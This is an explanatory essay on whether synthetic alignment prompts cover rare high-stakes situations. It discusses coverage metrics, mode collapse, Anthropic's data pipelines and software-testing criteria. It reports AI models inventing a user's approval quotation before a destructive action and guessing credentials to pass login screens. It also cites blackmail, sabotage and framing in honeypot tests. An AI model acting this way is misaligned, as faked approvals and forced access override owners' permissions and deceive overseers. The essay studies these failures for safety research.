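# Do synthetically generated prompts cover the rare situations where aligned behaviour matters most?

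## Synthetic prompts, rare situations and what it means to cover them

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text it starts from. A synthetic prompt is one written by a language model rather than a user. It can be a single question, a system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation) or a whole scenario with emails, files and tools. AI developers use synthetic prompts to train models to act as the developers intend, which is called alignment, and to test whether the training worked. A model's alignment training data consists of these prompts and the responses, documents and simulated environments that accompany them.

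Most use of language models is routine, but aligned behaviour matters most in the tiny share of cases where a wrong act would cause severe harm. The form of a request may not show how high the stakes are. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) judges stakes by what is at risk if the whole scenario goes wrong, whether or not the assistant refused or was polite. In one of its examples, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may use a function call to fetch last year's energy-consumption figures and another to issue a tornado warning, though only the warning could lead a town to evacuate.

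### How developers train a model to behave

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including a story about a treacherous AI. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a particular character. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models as training data. Anthropic then post-trained the model towards the values in Claude's "constitution", its published account of how Claude should act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version. Alignment work can begin before post-training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra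 mentions improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of post-training, developers pair a prompt with a response they approve of and train the model to make that response more likely. A model can write both the prompts and the responses. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers gave the model Qwen-3.6-27B a written description of one value, such as "non-condescending engagement". The model listed 100 domains of conversation where the value might matter and wrote realistic queries for each. It then answered the queries with the description as its system prompt. The researchers trained other models on the conversations that passed a quality filter. They did this for 66 values.

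In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt or acts in a simulated environment, and a grader scores the attempt rather than supplying an approved answer to copy. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a fixed rule, another language model or, as is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a "preference model" fitted to people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The behaviour the model learns therefore depends on what the grader rewards, including in situations its designers never anticipated.

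Synthetic document fine-tuning acts at an earlier stage of training. Developers generate documents that state certain facts and train the model on them much as it was trained on ordinary text (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026). According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), such projects commonly break a single specification into separate facts or values, then generate many documents that each reinforce a few of them. The documents may be blog posts, academic papers or short stories. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suspect that where safety training provides too little coverage, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, much of which came from science fiction. One reason to use synthetic documents is that they can change this expectation. They can also address dangerous cases directly, as in *Alignment Pretraining*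 (2026), whose targeted documents dealt entirely with AI behaviour in high-stakes settings.

### Why models write the prompts

Developers use synthetic data partly because of cost. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that they are using up the supply of real data and that privacy limits what they can take from the rest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company uses specialised models to produce data where real data is "comparatively scarce", and lists safety and evaluation among the purposes.

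These pressures are worst for the gravest situations. Real examples are few by definition, and many sit in medical records, private conversations or a company's incident files. Others could not be collected responsibly, because that would mean giving an untested model access to real systems. Kutasov and colleagues print a synthetic prompt that shows the advantage of writing one's own examples. The user claims to be the cybersecurity architect of a regional power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of network capacity, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the user asks how far to raise the limit. A developer could wait years for a real grid operator to start that conversation, and would not want the model to face it for the first time in real use.

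Synthetic prompts also let a developer specify the situation they want. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o for pairs of situations of similar length, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. They varied the domain, the people involved and the kind of impact. One request specified an environmental situation involving teachers and students, with stakes based on permanent harm.

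However, generating more text does not by itself cover the rare cases. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compared ways of covering a long list of safety-related patterns inside a model. Drawing examples from an existing safety dataset covered the rarer patterns only slowly. Undirected synthetic prompts on safety topics did somewhat better but still missed a substantial part of the list.

The same prompt can be used for training or testing. Paired with an approved response, it is a fine-tuning example. With a grader whose scores are used to update the model, it is a reinforcement learning task, and with a judge that only records the result, it is a test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their "honeypot" tests, which give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They report using the same sets of prompts for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,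 with similar effects.

If test prompts closely resemble training prompts, a good score may show only that the model has learned that sort of prompt. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment tests do not share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. Its main behavioural audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. A second model then improvises the details over about 4,100 sessions, playing the user and inventing tool results, so it still writes much of what the tested model reads.

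### Three measures of coverage

"Coverage" can mean at least three things, and the same set of prompts can have very different coverage depending on which is meant. Let S be the set of all kinds of situation a model may encounter, and D the kinds that appear in the prompt set. Let p(s) be the share of real use that falls in kind s, and L(s) the loss, in any unit, if the model misbehaves there.

- Share of kinds reached = (number of kinds in D) ÷ (number of kinds in S)
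- Share of real use reached = Σ p(s), summed over s in D
- Share of expected harm reached = [Σ p(s)L(s), summed over s in D] ÷ [Σ p(s)L(s), summed over s in S]

Suppose there are only two kinds of situation. Ordinary use makes up 99.99% of traffic and has a loss of 1, while a rare kind makes up 0.01% and has a loss of 100,000. Ordinary use then contributes 0.9999 × 1 = 0.9999 to the expected harm, and the rare kind contributes 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10, for a total of 10.9999. A prompt set that omits the rare kind covers half of the kinds and 99.99% of use, but only 0.9999 ÷ 10.9999, or about 9%, of the expected harm. A set containing only the rare kind would cover 0.01% of use and about 91% of the expected harm.

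The share of kinds is the easiest figure to produce and the easiest to inflate. Software testers have long reported a similar figure for the lines or branches of a program, but a program has a definite number of lines, while there is no definite number of kinds of situation. Splitting ordinary use into 999 finer kinds raises the deficient prompt set's share from 50% to 99.9% without adding any prompts.

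A safety team should care about the share of expected harm, but that share depends on L, which is mostly guesswork for events that have never happened. If L for the rare kind were 10,000, the deficient set would cover 50% of expected harm. If it were a million, the set would cover 1%. A tenfold error in L is quite plausible, and it moves the answer from tolerable to hopeless.

A share of one in ten thousand is also plausible. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. This figure gives a sense of scale, but it is not a value of p(s) because it counts misbehaviour rather than opportunities for it. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a million completions would contain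 a hundred such acts.

Developers already reason in these terms when they argue that a model is safe to use. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that expected harm is low from unknown, severe, "context-dependent" misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only in some settings. The company lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In the notation above, such a form would be a kind missing from D with a larger L than anyone assigned.

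### Presence in the data and good behaviour

The three formulas measure only the set of prompts, so a model trained on prompts with a full score on all three could still behave terribly. We can tell whether a situation is in the data by reading the data, but we have to test the model to find out whether it behaves well in that situation. To find out whether it would have behaved well without the data, someone has to train a comparable model without the data and test that one too.

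Let q(s) be the probability that the model misbehaves in a situation of kind s. The expected harm from that kind is then p(s)q(s)L(s). If training on some data changes the probability from q₀(s) to q₁(s), it reduces the expected harm by p(s)L(s)[q₀(s) − q₁(s)]. Including such situations in the data doesn't guarantee that this reduction is large, or even positive.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined a honeypot very similar to those in the test. Although the training data covered the situation, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new responses to the same sort of synthetic honeypot, using temporary instructions that led the assistant to reason openly about its ethical obligations. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. The prompts had hardly changed, so the gain came from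 better responses, which can't be measured by counting the situations covered.

Including a rare situation in training can also do harm. Anthropic discovered during training that some of its computer-use environments opened on a login screen without supplying the password. A model that guessed "admin" and "admin123" could get in and earn the reward. Alignment data should include situations like this, where an agent faces a barrier it has no permission to pass, but here the training taught the wrong response. In a later test with containers that had not shown the fault, every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in every run.

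Good behaviour in a situation does not prove that the situation was in the training data, or that any particular data caused the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour of agents largely to safety data that was almost all chat, so gaps can matter. Yet they also cut the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and positive stories about AI, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The result is informative because they compared it with a model trained without the documents, whereas a low rate on its own could have come from any part of the training.

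Researchers mostly report on the second question. Zhang and colleagues observe that most evaluations of generated data measure only how much a trained model improves on later tasks, while direct examination of the data remains underdeveloped. A test score can't show how a model behaves in situations the test leaves out, and rare situations are the most likely to be missing from both the training prompts and the test.

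### No list and no sure judge

All three measures of coverage depend on S, and nobody has S. Kutasov and colleagues say they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which Claude might misbehave. Records of real use help with the common kinds, but they contain almost nothing about a kind that turns up once in ten million conversations, and nothing about one that will first arise when a customer connects the model to a new tool. Missing kinds also make coverage look higher than it is. A team that had never thought of the rare kind in the worked example would leave it out of both the prompts and the total, and would calculate 100% coverage on every measure when its prompts covered only 9% of expected harm. Asking a language model to list the situations offers limited protection if the same model writes the prompts, because whatever it leaves off the list may also be missing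 from the prompts.

Even if the list existed, someone would still have to decide the right act for each entry, and the hard entries are hard for people too. In the power-grid example, Claude declines to recommend a number, suggests different levels of approval for actions of different severity, and returns the decision to the operator's own staff. That seems sensible, but an engineer in the middle of an attack might call it evasive, and it is not obvious who should settle the matter. Automated judges have the same difficulty. When Kutasov and colleagues selected honeypot transcripts by their preference model's scores, the resulting training worked even less well than the version that left misbehaviour at 15%. They believe the preference model was poor at judging appropriate conduct in such settings.

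More testing does not remove either obstacle. Anthropic concedes that its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and scenarios with several agents, which it could in principle fix by writing more such scenarios. But it says behavioural evaluation is inherently limited because some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well.

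## How models write prompts, and where rare situations drop out

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues published the steps Claude follows to write alignment data for Anthropic, along with much of the wording of its instructions. One pipeline (a fixed sequence of such steps) produces conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, including the power-grid conversation. Another produces documents about Claude's constitution. The team did not measure which situations either pipeline misses, so any account of what drops out at a particular step is inferred from the instructions. The measurements of lost variety come from experiments with other generators.

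### From a concern to a conversation

The advice pipeline begins with a short statement of a concern, in this case that a model is "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". It then runs as follows:

1. Claude reads the concern and the constitution, and lists principles from the constitution that seem relevant.
2. For each principle, Claude proposes types of prompt. The team left this step very open so that the model could explore.
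3. For each combination of principle and type, Claude invents a scenario meant to test whether a model holds to the principle.
4. Claude writes the system prompt and the user's message.
5. A model answers the prompt. Claude reviews the scenario, prompt and answer together and rewrites the prompt, partly to remove habits that keep recurring, such as users who introduce themselves by name.
6. A model answers the new prompt under temporary instructions that include part of the constitution, and a fresh instance of Claude rewrites the answer to fit the constitution more closely.

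Everything in the finished set comes from the concern, and people tend to write down concerns about failures they have already noticed. A worry about extreme, self-interested action leads more naturally to blackmail and sabotage than to an agent that invents a user's approval to finish a routine job, which Anthropic has also seen. The lists of principles and prompt types have a similar weakness, because later steps only add detail within the categories Claude has already named.

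When Claude writes the scenarios, the team aims for a "difficult, moderately high stakes problem", and gives the example of a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. That level seems sensible for teaching a model to reason about ethics, but it leaves the gravest situations outside the target. The pipeline does sometimes produce graver scenarios, such as the power-grid conversation, which Kutasov and colleagues say they picked at random.

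The rewriting in step 5 probably poses the greatest risk to extreme cases. The guidance warns Claude not to let a scenario become unbelievable, for example by telling a model that it is the president of the United States. If a model refuses to take part, the guidance treats this as a sign that the scenario is "too extreme or unrealistic" and recommends making it more believable or telling the model that it is playing a role. This is reasonable, because a model that recognises that a scenario is invented may learn only how to behave in obvious fictions. But refusing is the right response in some rare situations, and a reviewer who treats refusal as a fault in the prompt will soften those situations. Telling the model that it is playing a role also changes the situation, because the model no longer takes it to be real.

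Two other pieces of guidance could have similar effects. Claude should avoid system prompts that say the model has tools or information it plainly lacks, unless the prompt explains how the model would get them. This makes scenarios about agents with dangerous access harder to write than scenarios about advice. Claude should also make users' messages shorter and less tidy, with less background, because real people often just ask a question. The guidance allows long messages where the information matters. Still, the background shows what is at stake in the power-grid conversation, and an editor who cut too much of it would leave an ordinary question about a threshold.

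Skipping the prompt-rewriting step did not change misbehaviour in the team's honeypot tests by more than the margin of error. Those tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, so they could not show whether the rewriting had removed other kinds of situations.

### From document types to drafts

In the document pipeline, Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. One subtype is a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype in a single context window (the text a model can see at one time) so that it can avoid repeating itself. A new instance then edits each draft, and a final step scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and filters out the poor ones.

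The drafting instructions forbid common names, particularly "Chen", "Johnson", "Miller", "Smith", "Martinez", "Sarah" and "Emily", presumably because these had turned up too often. The ban removes a visible sign of repetition, but giving a grid operator named Emily a rarer name doesn't change the situation in the story.

Other rules restrict the content of the documents, which must not be "too outlandish or fantastical", show Claude misbehaving, or contain facts about the world beyond the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues explain that the model might learn falsehoods from invented facts and copy misbehaviour it reads about. These rules probably make serious situations vague. It is hard to write convincingly about a dosing error or a failing dam without detailed claims about drugs or dams, and the editor is told to be especially critical of such claims.

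### Why models return to the same few ideas

At every open-ended step the generator chooses what to write about, and language models tend to make the same few choices, which researchers call mode collapse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model five prompts, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words that included "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". The models were small and the prompts gave almost no direction, but the researchers saw similar behaviour in larger models and with more complex prompts. All four models used much the same story elements, so a developer who had several companies' models write prompts might gain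 less variety than expected.

Conversations show the same pattern. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Pro 1.5 invent 100,000 short online conversations. They told it to pick a group of people, then a topic for that group, and to be "creative and unpredictable". They also had to tell it not to choose thumb wrestling "no matter what you do". They compared 10,000 of these conversations with 10,000 real exchanges from a 4chan politics board, and with 10,000 that Gemini had rewritten to remove offensive content. Although Gemini could choose any topic, its invented conversations were less varied than those from the politics board. On average, two synthetic conversations overlapped in their two-word phrases about three times as much as two real ones (a score of 0.012 against 0.0037), while the rewritten ones scored 0.0038. The synthetic conversations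 also formed several tight clusters apart from the real ones when the researchers mapped the texts by embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.

One explanation is typicality bias, which was presented with Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique from 2025. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises the argument. People who compare two responses tend to prefer the one to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Training on their preferences then rewards text for being conventional. A more accurate preference model does not help, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

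The standard formula for this kind of training shows how strong the effect could be. If π₀(y) is the model's original probability of writing y, r(y) the reward, and β a setting that keeps the model near its starting point, the ideal trained model writes y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reward is the true quality of y plus a bonus for typicality, α × log π₀(y). The probability is then proportional to

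π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Suppose two scenarios of equal quality have original probabilities of 99% and 1%. If α equals β, training squares both probabilities, giving 0.9801 and 0.0001, so the rarer scenario falls from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. This value of α is only an illustration, but any positive value makes the rarer scenario less likely.

Typicality bias is only part of the explanation. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories as in contemporary novels, and it is uncommon in web text too. If training only amplified what was already common, we would expect more common names. The Allen Institute publishes its model's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for a source there. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised examples,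 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and so towards harmless stories about lighthouse keepers. If they are right, developers who use models to imagine dangerous situations are relying on models trained to prefer inoffensive material.

Repetition also builds up because separate requests share no memory. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated the request until they had 200 batches. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions nearly duplicated one from the first 50 batches. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Nobody seems to have published this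 figure for alignment prompts.

### Asking for unlikely answers and keeping a memory

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several answers, with a probability for each, to try to elicit less typical answers as well. Lingo and Chhajer tested a variant that uses the stated probabilities as a filter. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely another model would be to offer the same idea, and their program discarded every idea rated at 10% or more. It discarded a smart water bottle, rated at 45%, and kept shipping containers made of compressed farm waste, rated at 3%.

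With this filter alone, near-duplicates among packaging ideas fell from 5.6% to 3.2% on average over two or three runs, a difference within the variation between runs. The ratings also barely correlated (−0.065) with an idea's distance from the centre of all the ideas, a measure of how typical it was. The experiment does not test Verbalized Sampling in its original form, but it gives little reason to trust a model's own estimate that a scenario is unusual. Even a scenario that models seldom write may be neither rare in real use nor dangerous.

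Dynamic Context Evolution adds two mechanisms to the filter. It stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ideas that are too close to an old one. Before each batch, it also rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas, areas with too many ideas and categories with too few. The rewritten prompt includes one of four instructions, such as to reverse a common assumption or take the viewpoint of an aerospace engineer. The process costs about 50 cents per thousand candidates.

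Near-duplicates fell to zero in all three subjects, but the rejection rule guarantees this, because Lingo and Chhajer counted duplicates using the same similarity threshold their program uses to reject ideas. When they measured the packaging ideas again with a different embedding model, even ordinary prompting produced only 0.8% duplicates. The number of distinct clusters of ideas is better evidence of breadth. The full method gave 17 or 18 clusters in every run, while ordinary prompting gave 2, 14 and 17. But ordinary prompting produced more clusters when a cluster could contain as few as three ideas. Text classifiers trained on the results did twice as well as the baseline on packaging. On exam questions, they did far worse than the baseline until the researchers loosened the rejection rule and kept more examples.

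A memory of past outputs can help a generator avoid repeating itself, but it doesn't record ideas the generator has never considered. For example, GPT-5-mini invented 707 category labels for 950 packaging ideas, so almost every category looked thin, and the instruction to fill thin categories meant little.

Rejecting near-duplicates could also remove alignment prompts that differ in a small but important way. If two long scenarios describe an agent about to delete a database, and differ only in whether the owner has approved the deletion, their embeddings would probably be very similar. The program might then reject the second as a repeat, even though a model needs to learn the difference between them. Lingo and Chhajer acknowledge that ideas with similar embeddings may serve different functions.

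### Anchoring prompts in documented harm

A developer can give the generator outside material instead of relying on what it invents. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for sensitive subjects. A language model drafts the top two levels of a taxonomy, and experts correct them. The experts disagreed too much to write the third, most specific level by hand for each new evaluation, so a model trained on 2,576 expert examples writes it. The system then searches the web for credible sources on each entry, extracts details such as the country and the group affected, and puts them into a template to produce the prompts.

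The researchers tested four models with these prompts, with prompts from published human-written datasets, and with generic prompts that a model wrote from only a description of the subject. An automated judge decided which responses failed. For medical advice, a response failed if it answered with neither a warning nor a statement of the model's role. For self-harm, a response failed if the judge did not consider it safe.

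| Subject and model | Human-written prompts | Generic synthetic prompts | NodeSyn prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, model A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, model B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice, model C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice, model D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm, model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Self-harm, model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
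| Self-harm, model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| Self-harm, model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

Rashid and colleagues report failure rates up to five times those of human-written prompts. The highest ratio comes from model C on self-harm, and the other seven range from about 1 to 3. On medical advice, human-written prompts produced failures two to six times as often as the generic ones, so a developer who relied on the generic prompts would have thought the models much safer than they were.

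The third level of the taxonomy seems to have helped. Adding it raised the average failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8% on medical advice and from 13.8% to 16.5% on self-harm. People checked 700 of the judge's ratings and found errors in 8.6%. That error rate matters for the smaller differences but not for the largest.

A high failure rate doesn't show that a prompt set has good coverage, because the set can reach that rate by hitting one weakness hundreds of times. Here, questions about malpractice liability and emergency protocols accounted for most of the medical failures. Searching for sources improves on a model's guesses, but it also limits the prompts to harms that somebody has already documented, so it helps little with harms that have not happened yet.

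### Learning from real conversations

Synthetic conversations can be modelled on real ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) does this for mathematics tutoring and emotional support. It represents each conversation as a sequence of moves, such as probing a student's knowledge or giving direct guidance. A generative flow network learns to produce new sequences, and a language model turns each one into dialogue.

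A flow network builds a sequence one move at a time and is trained to produce each complete sequence with a probability proportional to its score. If the only two possible sequences score 3 and 1, it should produce them 75% and 25% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the score, so it would tend to produce only the first. Here the score measured how closely a sequence resembled the real conversations.

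The flow network's conversations covered 0.57 or 0.59 of the range of real tutoring conversations, depending on which language model wrote the dialogue. Held-out real conversations covered 0.96. Reinforcement learning with a matching network and reward reached at most 0.17, and prompting a language model with examples and scenarios, but no plan of moves, reached at most 0.09. The flow network's improvement over these two methods is large, but it applies to two subjects that already had an established list of moves.

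Asthana and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic conversations and tested whether they could recognise three outcomes in real ones. For two of them, whether the student's confusion was resolved and whether the student had a moment of insight, the flow network's data worked as well as or better than the other synthetic data. It did not help with the third and rarest, whether the conversation had drifted off topic. A classifier trained on real conversations scored 0.89 on drift, while those trained on synthetic data scored between 0.48 and 0.50. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 0.48, which implies that this outcome, presumably no drift, made up more than nine-tenths of the test conversations. So the synthetic data taught the classifiers almost nothing about drift, which is itself far more common than the emergencies that concern a safety team.

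Jiang and colleagues keep closer to real examples by having a model rewrite each one, removing only what makes it unsuitable. Their comparison with the 4chan messages showed that the rewrites are about as varied as the originals. Rewriting could also make it possible to use private records, where many grave situations are recorded. In a test on more than 20,000 synthetic sentences, the model removed 99% of the personal identifiers, while a commercial detection service found 53%. Real medical notes may prove harder.

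Rewriting can also remove the situation along with the offensive words. The instructions for the 4chan messages call for a "neutral, inoffensive and safe version". A neutral version of a threatening message may no longer contain the threat, which may be what the model needs to learn to handle. Rewriting also cannot add events that are missing from the original messages.

Fine-tuning a generator on real data can bring the variety of its output closer to that of people. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, for both models and people. A higher rate means less variety. On three large social surveys, three of their four models initially had median rates between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human rate. After enough fine-tuning on real answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than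 people, and fine-tuning reduced their variety. Mode collapse therefore isn't inevitable in language models, but correcting it requires a large sample of real data, which developers lack for rare high-stakes situations.

### More variety without more rare situations

Most of these experiments measure variety, but a set of prompts can become much more varied without gaining any rare situations. One reason is that common measures of variety are based on wording. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made seven sets of synthetic short stories with increasing variety by giving the generator more topics. They measured variety as the number of different five-word sequences divided by the total number of five-word sequences, so repeated phrasing lowers the score. As variety rose, the stories moved further from real ones, with a standard measure of distance between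 distributions rising from 2.45 for the least varied set to 3.02 for the most varied. The study used small models and a narrow task. Models trained on the more varied sets predicted real stories better, but never as well as models trained on real stories, even when the synthetic set was more varied than the real one.

Measures based on repetition have another blind spot, because common cases dominate them. Suppose real conversations fall into three kinds, with shares of 50%, 49.99% and 0.01%. The chance that two random conversations are of the same kind is the sum of the squared shares:

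0.5² + 0.4999² + 0.0001² ≈ 0.4999

If a generator never produces the rare kind and splits its output evenly between the other two, the chance that two of its prompts are of the same kind is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The ratio between the two figures is 1.0002. By this measure the generator's variety is almost perfectly calibrated, even though it leaves out the kind of situation a safety team may care about most.

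Even a generator that reproduced real conversations perfectly would include the rare kind only once in 10,000 prompts, which is too seldom for most training sets, so developers have to over-sample it deliberately. Asthana and colleagues suggest changing the flow network's score to favour particular conversations, such as tutoring sessions with prolonged confusion. Developers can also combine values from a list of scenario factors or target particular features inside a model. Giving the rare kind a thousand times its natural weight would raise it to about 9% of the prompts. Extra weight would still not add a kind that has no real examples and is on nobody's list.

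## What software testing learned about coverage and fault finding

Software testers, like a safety team testing prompts, cannot try every input, so they have long needed a way to decide whether the inputs they have tried are enough. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) opens with that remark and surveys two decades of attempts to say what a good set of tests can show.

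The main tool is the test adequacy criterion, a rule for judging a set of tests against a program and its specification (an account of what the program should do). The rule can either determine whether testing may stop or give the tests a score from 0 to 1. A team can turn the score into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold, such as 80%. A coverage criterion is an adequacy criterion that lists things for the tests to exercise, and its score is the share they have exercised.

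### A program of five lines

Suppose an agent must have the owner's approval before it deletes any file, and a programmer writes this check:

```
def may_delete(approved, shared):
    allowed = True
    if shared:
        allowed = approved
    return allowed
```

The programmer checked approval for shared files but forgot to check it for unshared ones. The function therefore wrongly allows an unshared file to be deleted without approval, but gives the right answer for the other three possible inputs.

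Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. One test, with a shared file and no approval, executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. The function correctly refuses, but no test has shown what happens when the file is not shared. Branch coverage counts both directions of each decision, so it is 50%. Adding a test with an unshared file and approval raises it to 100%, and the function again gives the right answer. The tests now score 100% on both criteria but miss the fault, because neither criterion requires the one combination that reveals it.

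A stricter criterion, path coverage, requires the tests to follow every route through the program. This function has only two routes, so the same two tests are enough. A program with a loop can have infinitely many routes. Researchers in the 1970s hoped to find a criterion that would guarantee a program was correct if it passed tests meeting that criterion, but they soon recognised that no computable criterion could do this in general.

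One criterion subsumes another if every set of tests that satisfies it also satisfies the other. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because tests that take every branch must also run every reachable statement. Phyllis Frankl and Elaine Weyuker proved in 1993 that the stricter criterion does not always find more faults, because subsumption compares what the criteria require, and two testers can meet the same requirement with very different tests.

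Zhu, Hall and May describe a later result about when the assumption holds. If testers choose inputs without looking at the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop, the stricter criterion finds faults at least as well, partly because it requires more tests. This is not guaranteed if they write tests to satisfy the criterion. A developer who gives a language model a list of situations and asks for a prompt on each is also creating tests to satisfy a criterion. The model can satisfy an entry such as "irreversible action, no human oversight" with a bland scenario that just fits the description.

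### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures a set of tests by its ability to catch faults that someone has planted. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. If a test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original, it "kills" the mutant. Some mutants always behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and the score leaves them out:

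mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

A tester might make four mutants of the deletion check. The first starts with `allowed = False`, the second reverses the `if` condition, and the third replaces `approved` with `not approved`. The two existing tests kill all three. The fourth drops the condition, so it always follows the owner's decision. It survives because it gives the same answers as the original on both tests, which makes the mutation score 75%. To kill it, the tester has to find an input on which the two programs differ, and the only one is an unshared file without approval. The mutant refuses that deletion and the original allows it, which exposes the fault that full branch coverage missed.

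Mutation testing assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, so that real faults resemble small changes, and that tests which catch simple faults also tend to catch complicated ones. Zhu, Hall and May call these very strong assumptions whose truth is not self-evident.

An older method, error seeding, uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones exist. If tests find 40 of 50 planted faults and 20 real ones, the estimate is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 real faults, of which five remain. Planted faults are usually easier to find than real ones, so the estimate tends to be too low. An auditor who plants gaps in training data to test a coverage check should expect the same bias.

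### Does coverage predict fault finding?

By 2014 several studies had found that sets of tests with higher coverage caught more faults, but most had used small programs, and some had not accounted for the number of tests. A larger set of tests usually runs more code and has more chances to catch a fault. Coverage might therefore look useful only because it rises with the number of tests.

To separate the two, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites (sets of tests) by drawing at random from the developers' own tests, making 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, from three tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough. They ranked the suites by coverage and by the share of mutants killed, then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the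 two rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

When size was ignored, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program. When size was held fixed, τ always fell, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

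The researchers also scored each suite on only the mutants in code it had executed. This removes the advantage of running more code and measures how well the tests check the code they do run. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and this score was generally low. Stricter forms of coverage predicted the results no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal poorly tested parts of a program, but high coverage does not show that the tests are effective. They advised against using a coverage figure as a target.

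The researchers assumed that all mutants the developers' full suite had failed to kill were equivalent to the original program, and so removed up to 35% of the mutants. Some of these were probably real faults that the developers' tests were too weak to catch, and a study of blind spots would ideally have kept them.

### The argument over suite size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argued that experiments should not hold size fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that. Size is therefore partly a result of seeking coverage, so controlling for it also removes some of the benefit of coverage. Drawing 300 tests at random also does not resemble how people or automatic tools build a suite.

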